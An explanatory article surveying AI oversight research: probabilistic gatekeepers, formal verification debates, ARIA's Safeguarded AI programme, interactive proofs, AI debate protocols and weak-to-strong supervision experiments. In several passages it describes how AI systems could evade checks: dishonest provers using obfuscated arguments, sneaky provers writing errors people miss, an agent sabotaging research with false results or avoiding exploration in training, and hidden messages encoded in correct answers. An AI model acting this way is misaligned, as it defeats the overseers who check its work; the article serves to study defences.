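Bengio has proposed a gatekeeper that uses many theories of how the world works rather than a single world model. A non-agentic AI, which answers questions but has no goals and takes no actions, would use these theories to estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm. The gatekeeper would block the action if that probability were too high. Bengio and colleagues worked out bounds for this approach in 2024. In 2025 they described Scientist AI, a broader design that could act as a guardrail for untrusted AI agents.

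Suppose the AI gives a 99% probability to a theory on which an action causes harm one time in a thousand, and 1% to a theory on which it causes harm half the time. The average risk is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 1% would allow the action. But if the second theory is true, the risk is 50%. A more cautious gatekeeper would use the worst estimate from any theory that is still plausible, and block the action.

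The gatekeeper can ignore theories below a certain probability because the true theory is unlikely to fall that low under Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The true theory can lose probability through bad luck, but if the data come from that theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its probability never rises. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of one in a thousand, so this value starts at 1,000. The chance that it ever reaches 100,000 is then at most 1,000/100,000, or 1%. So with at least 99% probability, the true theory always stays above one in 100,000, and a gatekeeper that uses the highest risk estimate from all theories above that level will not underestimate the risk.

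This bound is a proven theorem, and it holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, provided that the true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, is among those the AI considers. If the AI considers neither, more data won't help. The bound also requires a correct definition of harm and correctly calculated probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually infeasible, so they describe neural networks that learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. The approximation should improve with more training, but the proof doesn't cover a partly trained network.

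The caution can also make the gatekeeper useless. As many as 100,000 theories could each have a probability of one in 100,000, and any one of them could block an action. A gatekeeper that ignored more theories would block fewer good actions, but it might ignore the true theory.

### Dickson's objections about physics and biology

Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that physical, digital and social systems can all be "precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, countered that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even if they did, nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions to use them.

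Omohundro replied that physicists do have the rules for everyday life, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything except extreme cases such as black holes and the early universe. He is probably right, since no experiment on ordinary matter is known to contradict these theories. But physicists can't yet calculate the properties of even an oxygen nucleus directly from its quarks, let alone those of a virus. Engineers use simpler equations and know from experiments how accurate they are, and a proof based on those equations inherits their errors. So Dickson's practical conclusion still holds, although his reason for it was partly wrong.

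For some systems, Omohundro has a better answer to the problem of starting conditions, which is that a proof doesn't always have to simulate what will happen. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from that point. If E is at most 1 joule and k is 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 cm. The proof doesn't require the weight's exact position or speed. Engineers can often design machines to make such proofs possible, but the human body wasn't designed to allow them.

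Dickson's main biological example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argued that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for a whole-body simulation are also missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

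A reader replied to Dickson that the actual proposal was much narrower and aimed only to prove that a machine can't make certain pathogens. Omohundro suggested that a machine should refuse any DNA sequence that lacks an approving body's digital signature. Neither proposal requires simulating a human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection to that is convincing. With the signature scheme, a proof can show that the machine obeys the approving body, but not that the body's decisions are safe.

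Even a successful proof may cover only a small part of the danger. According to Dickson, engineers used a formal verification tool on the software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If each failure has one cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

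Omohundro pointed to bridges as evidence that models of the physical world can support lasting safety. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. An AI could write a bridge design with a Lean proof that the design follows all the engineers' rules. This would catch honest mistakes, but the rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A malicious AI could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses, for instance under a pattern of traffic that nobody had considered. The same problem affects every world model. If 1% of the actions classified as safe under the model are dangerous, an AI that wants to cause harm can search for those actions.

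### An unknown bug on somebody else's computer

Another participant in the same debate gave an example that involves no physics. A program sends ordinary requests to database servers across the internet, and one old server has an unknown bug that a particular sequence of harmless-looking requests would trigger. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that the program will never send that sequence.

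The program's code is available, so one can prove that the program avoids its own bugs. But to prove that it never triggers a bug in a server it contacts, the specification would have to describe a bug that nobody has found, or the world model would have to include the exact code of every server that the program might contact. One could prove that the program never sends anything, but such a program would be useless. Restricting it to a list of allowed servers would help only if someone had verified those servers too.

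Omohundro's answer was to protect the infrastructure instead. If people replace vulnerable servers with verified ones, what an AI sends them matters much less. He said that he and Tegmark mainly want software, hardware and institutions that a hostile AI can't exploit, and don't expect to predict everything it might do. The plan is sensible, and the Signal work shows that parts of it are feasible. But the proof covers the server, not the AI, so an AI can still do harm through any system that nobody has replaced. Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous.

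### Proofs that travel with physical objects

Anyone who receives a program with a proof can run a checker on the exact code they have. The buyer of a physical device, such as a DNA machine, can also check the mathematics, but still has to find out whether the device in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Someone may have built it badly or changed a part.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the UK programme of that name, lists this among the open problems. Omohundro's answer relies on hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so a machine that somebody had opened could no longer identify itself as genuine. It also requires reliable records of who made each part and how it has been maintained. These measures would make many attacks harder, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory, the sensors and the records.

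A device can differ from its description even when nobody has opened it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads some memory cells to change bits in neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as a perfect store of ones and zeros doesn't cover this. A more detailed description of the chip could include Rowhammer now that it is known, but might still omit the next such effect.

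### What happened to the UK programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million to try to put these ideas into practice. The programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) predicted that people would eventually model the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends, in a form that humans could audit.

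Under the original plan, researchers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A team would train specialised AI to use the tools, and others would apply the results to areas such as energy and transport. ARIA hoped that producing useful systems with mathematical guarantees would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

ARIA cancelled the second part shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published afterwards, in late November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The £18 million for this work went to the tools instead.

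Ammann, who wrote the second programme thesis as the programme's director, says the programme also changed direction because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. It would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The first reason doesn't count against Guaranteed Safe AI, because ordinary models had become good at writing proofs, which was one of the things the approach needed. The second is more damaging, because a gatekeeper can only protect people from an AI if the AI's developer uses one.

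The programme also changed what it would verify first. Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. The 2026 thesis also starts with cybersecurity. It cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Dalrymple made the change because results come faster in computing and because there was less time than he had thought. The choice also avoids the hardest part of the original plan, since it is much easier to describe a processor correctly than to model society.

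Physical systems are still planned for later. Among other methods, Ammann wants the tools to support the *Lyapunov function*, a quantity used to prove that a system settles down. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap between the actual temperature and the target every minute. The square of the gap is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the temperature must approach the target. Finding such a quantity by hand may be hopeless for a power grid, but an AI could propose one and a smaller program could check that it always falls. When a neural network controls the grid, that check is a neural network verification problem, so the same limits on network size apply.

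By May 2026 ARIA had closed its calls for proposals on the tools and allocated all the money for them. It still had money for applications, and Ammann was considering another call for proposals on those in 2027, the year the programme is due to end. The plan assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly. Ammann concedes that how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

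## How a limited verifier can question an unlimited prover: interactive proofs and debate

A gatekeeper's proof depends on a world model that may be wrong, but a claim in pure mathematics needs no world model. For such claims, a verifier with little computing power can check a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power by asking questions the prover can't predict. Much of the optimism about checking stronger AI with something weaker comes from this result. *Debate*, a proposed way of training AI systems, is an attempt to extend the result to questions that only people can judge.

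### Random questions

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He shows her one, puts both behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to bring out the same ball or the other. She has to say whether he switched, and they repeat the test twenty times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be confident that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

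Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such exchanges in 1985 under the name *interactive proofs*. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The prover has no time limit. The verifier is complete but not perfectly sound, since a dishonest prover has a small chance, the *soundness error*, of getting a false claim accepted. The verifier can reduce this error by asking more questions.

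In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE. One such problem is deciding who wins a game of Go on a board of any size, with a limit on the number of moves. Solving it may require considering every possible reply, but a powerful prover can convince a verifier that has considered almost none of them.

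### The sum-check protocol

The main tool in Shamir's proof is a way to check the sum of a huge number of terms. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = x + 2xy sums to 4 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. These four values (0, 0, 1 and 3) are easy to add, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts, so 12 equals 1 and 33 equals 0.

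1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as a variable. It sends the result, 4x.
2. The verifier checks that 4x gives the claimed total when x is 0 and 1: 0 + 4 = 4. It then picks a random x from 0 to 10, say 3. There 4x is 12, which equals 1, so the prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 1.
3. The prover sends g(3, y), which is 3 + 6y.
4. The verifier checks that 3 + 9 = 12 = 1. It picks a random y, say 5, where 3 + 6y is 33, which equals 0.
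5. The verifier works out g(3, 5) from the original formula. This is 3 + 30 = 33 = 0, which matches, so it accepts.

The verifier has evaluated g only once, at a point that isn't even part of the sum.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 5. It can't send 4x, because 0 + 4 is not 5. It might send 5x, which passes the check. But 5x agrees with 4x only at x = 0, since two different straight lines meet in at most one point. If the verifier picks 0, which happens with probability 1/11, the lie succeeds and the prover can tell the truth from then on. If the verifier picks 3, the prover must now justify a sum of 15 = 4 (mod 11) when the true value is 1, so it has to lie again. It could send 3 + 9y, which agrees with the true line 3 + 6y only at y = 0. If the verifier then picks 5, the false line gives 48 = 4, but g(3, 5) is 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

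The prover has two chances to be lucky, each with probability at most 1/11, so a false total survives with probability at most 2/11. With arithmetic modulo a larger prime p, the limit is 2/p. For p = 2¹²⁷ − 1, this is about one in 10³⁸. In general, with n variables, each appearing to at most the power d, the limit is nd/p, so even with 100 variables the risk is negligible. The prime must also be larger than any possible total. Modulo 11, a prover could claim a total of 15 and pass every check, because 15 and 4 leave the same remainder.

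The verifier must keep its choices secret until the prover has answered. A prover that knew x would be 3 could send 5 + 6x, which gives the false total of 5 but has the correct value, 1, at x = 3.

This way of checking sums is useful because a logical condition can be written as a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes ab and "not A" becomes 1 − a. Adding up the polynomial over all inputs counts the inputs that meet the condition, so a prover can show that no input meets it. In principle, a short exchange between prover and verifier could replace the huge tree of cases in neural network verification, provided someone has specified the network's arithmetic exactly.

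But the prover in such a conversation may have to do an exponential amount of work, which no real AI can do. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found *doubly efficient* proofs for a narrower set of problems, roughly those that many processors working in parallel can solve quickly. In these proofs, the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

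A verifier can check more with two provers than with one. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, describes how a verifier can check the provers' answers against each other, like those of suspects in separate rooms, and so verify computations that take exponentially many steps. The provers may agree on a story beforehand but must not communicate during the questioning. If the provers were AI systems, somebody would have to guarantee that they did not communicate.

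### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to act as the prover. A *self-proving* model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is right. A sound verifier rejects any wrong answer with high probability, whatever model produced it, so a user can check a particular answer, about which a high benchmark score gives little information.

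The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. These two checks are enough because any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so it cannot be larger than 53. The pair is often harder to find. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, one valid pair is −11 and 13.

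Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million weights, to imitate examples of accepted proofs. In one version, they then rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted one of the model's own attempts. In another, the examples also included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the pair by repeated division.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
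|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating proofs, then rewards | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with rewards was slow, taking over a month on one graphics processor. The model trained only to imitate proofs could not prove almost two-fifths of its correct answers, so its users would have had to discard those answers. This makes the model less useful but not less safe, because the verifier's soundness doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

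The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce certificates, but any computer can do the task directly in a fraction of a second. The method also needs a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. Nobody can write a sound verifier for questions such as whether a contract is fair. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes training the verifier as well, which widens the range of tasks but means the verifier is no longer proven sound.

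### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which has given the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy in this zero-sum game, so that people could later ask a trained model for an answer without holding a debate.

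One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose one model, the prover, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. It might give 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are only 10. The other model, the critic, picks the upper half, and the prover must split that the same way. After six splits, the prover may be left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, which contains about 10³⁰ numbers, the debate would take about 100 splits.

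Without the critic, a judge who chose a half at random each time would reach the lie in only one of 64 attempts in the small example, and almost never in the large one. The sum-check protocol needs no critic because a false polynomial differs from the true one at nearly every point, so a random check is very likely to find the error.

Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE by watching a debate, if the debaters play perfectly. A judge who only checks a single model's answer and evidence can decide only the questions in NP. Irving and colleagues called such results "analogies only", because no practical model plays perfectly.

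Debate and single-prover proofs therefore reach the same class of problems, but debate still works when part of the calculation is a human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that the classical single-prover results require the whole computation to be mathematically defined. The sum-check verifier, for example, had to evaluate g at x = 3 and y = 5. Suppose x and y instead stood for whether a contract includes each of two clauses. A debate judge would only have to assess contracts that could exist, and a lawyer could assess all four of those. The sum-check verifier would also need a judgement of a contract with x = 3 and y = 5, which cannot exist.

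Theorists use *oracle* to mean a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. A theorem *relativizes* if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. The theorem about debate relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

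The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said would have to be tested for each kind of question. It also depends on training that brings both models close to their best strategies. If the critic is much weaker than the prover, the prover can benefit from lying.

### Making honesty affordable

In the 2018 theorem, even the honest side may need exponential computing power. In the example with 10³⁰ numbers, the honest prover has to know exactly how many primes there are among them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The method also covers AI systems and human judgements that vary at random.

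*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one version. The prover goes through a computation step by step and states the probability of each next result. The critic can stop it at any step and dispute the stated probability, and the verifier settles that one dispute by consulting the oracle. For instance, the prover may claim that 70% of lawyers would call a clause fair when the true figure is 40%. The verifier could ask 100 randomly chosen lawyers, which is enough to distinguish 70% from 40%, without checking the other steps.

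The judge can need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reports that the number of places the judge needs to look at in the debate's record can grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem, so squaring the size would only double that number.

The main burden is on the prover, which has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, it would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. The prime-counting debate avoided this work by examining only one branch of the argument, but a dishonest prover can exploit that shortcut.

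### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a prover can break an easy question into parts so that everyone knows there is a mistake somewhere but nobody can find it. Her example relies on the fact that someone can know a number has factors without knowing what they are.

Fermat's little theorem implies that if 8051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2274, so 8051 isn't prime. The calculation is quick, but it doesn't reveal the factors, 83 and 97. A closely related test works for numbers hundreds of digits long, whose factors nobody can find in practice.

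Suppose a dishonest prover claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic knows from the test that the claim is false, but it can only guess which range to challenge. The prover then divides that range into ten more, and so on. The critic almost certainly ends up in a branch where every statement is true, so it loses.

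Here the critic could show the judge the test instead. But a model may recognise a false claim from patterns it learned in training, without having an argument it can show the judge. A rule that the prover loses any unresolved dispute would also punish honest provers whose arguments are hard to check. Obfuscated arguments have also appeared in practice, in Barnes's experiments.

### Putting a probability on each part

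*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic can win without finding the mistake. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the critic, now called the *estimator*, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one part to pursue and labels the estimate for it too high, too low or about right. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. After several rounds, a person judges the last statement.

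Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true, predict that exactly one is false, and so reject the overall claim. If the prover challenges one part's 90% as too low and a person then settles whether that part is true, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. But a prover that knew all ten parts were true would gain 0.5 every time against an estimator that gave each part only 50%.

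But an estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs all of them, the estimator can still give each 90% and say that one must be false. It then loses only 0.1 for denying a true claim. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in each round by a factor ρ, which depends on how sensitive the argument is to mistakes.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all five of its parts, ρ is 5. If it follows the majority of five parts that all agree, ρ is only 5/3, because at least three of them must be wrong to change the conclusion. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For ten rounds, that is about 165 debates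 when ρ is 5/3, but almost 10 million when ρ is 5, which is the number of branches in the whole argument.

The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, such as whether most studies support a drug. It works poorly for mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin them. The 2025 paper suggests requiring Lean proofs for the mathematics and using debate for the rest.

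Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for this protocol. If the prover knows the answer to every part and its argument is stable enough, it can win against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average gains, even when the argument is unstable. The extra computing power this estimator needs is bounded, but the bound grows rapidly with the number of parts. It includes a factor of q × 2³𐞥 for q parts, which is about 160,000 for five parts and 10 billion for ten.

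The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses a training procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Real training would have to find the estimator another way. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

The guarantee covers a trained prover's average accuracy, not the verdict in every debate. It assumes near-equilibrium play, in which the prover settles on a strategy, the estimator makes nearly the best reply, and the prover couldn't do much better with a different strategy. The prover then answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε, or more than 95% if ε is 1%. But the conditions on the arguments must hold on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the number of rounds. With the same ε, ten rounds and a ρ of 5/3, they can fail on only about one question in 28,000. Training on ordinary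 questions is unlikely to confirm that they fail so rarely, and the wrong answers, which could be nearly 5% of the total, could include the most important ones.

### One prover and a human oracle

Chen and colleagues returned to a single prover because they doubted that two AI models would be equally capable and that one of them would be truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that single-prover proofs cannot cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

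They get around this by requiring a *robust* computation, whose result doesn't change when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on 10,000 human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. The prover supplies all the questions and answers, and the verifier asks people 300 of the questions, chosen at random. If more than 1% of the prover's answers are false, this check has about a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% or fewer are false, the conclusion is still right.

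The full protocol is more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a prover could give correct answers to the wrong questions. It could also change its list after learning which entries the verifier wants to see. To prevent both, the prover first sends a *checksum*, a short summary that limits how it can change the list, and later proves that the questions follow from the earlier answers. Halving the fraction of errors the computation can tolerate roughly doubles the number of human judgements the verifier needs.

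Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion based on human judgement should be robust to people's mistakes, and that repeating questions can make it so. This works for majority votes and averages, but not for their own leading example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and nine lawyers judge each one. A prover can make a bad clause look good by falsifying five of these 9,000 judgements. To catch this reliably, the verifier would need at least 1,800 spot checks, which is more than one for each clause. A back door in a computer program raises the same problem, because it may need only one bad line in a million.

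They also give a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, where the verifier needs only one value from the oracle. Any database, but not human judgement, can be converted into such a polynomial, although calculating that value may mean going through the whole database. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026) constructs more interactive proofs with oracles but also restricts them to robust computations.

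### Human judges and trained models

In these theorems, the oracle's answer defines what is true. If most lawyers share a mistaken view of a clause, even a perfect protocol will confirm their mistake, and asking more lawyers won't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the remaining problems. A model may also mislead a judge by wording the last question persuasively, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

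Training may not reach the equilibrium that the debate theorems assume. A model can't learn that an honest argument wins if it never tries one, and a model that wanted to keep its present behaviour might avoid trying. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) therefore includes guarantees about exploration, meaning that the model tries enough different behaviour during training. The paper considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

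Buhl and colleagues' argument that the agent is safe has four steps. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must mean that it is mostly honest. It must not become much less honest while in use, which they hope to ensure by continuing to train it. The work must also tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate mainly concern the second step, and Buhl and colleagues describe research still needed to make the whole argument convincing.

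An interactive proof also does not reveal why the system gave a correct answer, so it does not show that the system is safe to leave in charge of anything else.

Correct answers can carry a hidden message. If a question has 1,024 equally good answers, a model's choice among them can encode ten bits of information. Over 1,000 such questions, the model could pass about 1,250 characters of text to another copy of itself, and a verifier that checked only whether the answers were right would accept every answer.

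## A weaker model as the judge: what experiments have found

Since the theorems about debate assume near-perfect play, only experiments can show how well a weaker model judges a stronger one in practice. Researchers usually run these experiments on questions with known answers so they can count the judge's mistakes, but people would most need such a judge for questions without known answers.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

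Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could learn a task from a weak one that often gets it wrong. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To see how well the student could have done, they also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers.

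They reported the result as the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, or 50%. A student no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts.

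| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

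The worst result came from the task closest to how companies train their assistants.

A student can do better than its labels because it learned a lot before it saw them, so the labels mainly show it which task to do. But the students also copied mistakes, agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student would copy its supervisor perfectly and do no better.

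To reduce the copying, they rewarded the student for making confident predictions even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student disagrees with its supervisor and is right, but it would also reinforce disagreements that came from the student having different aims.

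Burns and colleagues also explain why supervising a superhuman model may be harder than supervising the student models in their experiments. A superhuman model will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than the student models imitated those of a small model. The student models had also been trained on many examples of people doing the experiments' tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman performance.

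Later work mostly confirmed that the size of the gap between the models matters. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, on an image benchmark, the share recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the student can't outperform its supervisor in this way without earlier training.

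The highest score so far came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), used two small open models with about half a billion and four billion weights. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, then found a method that recovered 97%, for about $18,000.

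According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They tested only one method on that model and used a simple way of reading its preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. For now, a near-perfect score on one pair of small models is weak evidence that a method will work on any other pair.

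### Solutions that a small model can check

A student in these experiments does not have to justify its answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the problems were school mathematics with known answers.

In each round of training, the small verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on both kinds of solution from all earlier rounds.

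The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. People got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had trained only with a small model. That is encouraging for using small models as stand-ins for people. But people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training had also produced a model that was good at writing errors people miss.

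Kirchner and colleagues required only that the verifier rarely accept wrong solutions from models of the same family that had limited training, so it is not sound in the way a proof checker is. A more capable prover, or one trained for longer, might still fool it.

Training the prover to be easy to check also made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer. In their experiments with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.

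Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The translator also starts from a fixed answer, so its solution need not show how the solver reached that answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn how the solver works, but not for checking the answer if the verifier can reliably tell whether the solution is valid.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

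Debate has helped more when the judge lacks information than when it lacks ability. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a strong model defend opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Accuracy rose from 48% without a debate to 76% with one when weaker models judged, and from 60% to 88% when humans did.

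The debaters argued largely with quotations, and software marked those that really appeared in the story. This gave the judge a small, reliable check that most disputes don't offer. The advantage of debate also shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding the relevant passage.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Debate did better on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen side. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

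The comparison with consultancy is also a little unfair, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time will inevitably mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Such behavior is a realistic danger with a deceptive AI, but it doesn't fairly represent an honest one.

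### Debate with newer models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both of these features by letting the judge see the whole problem and not making any model defend a position it would reject. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with the same procedure without the critic.

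The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
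| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
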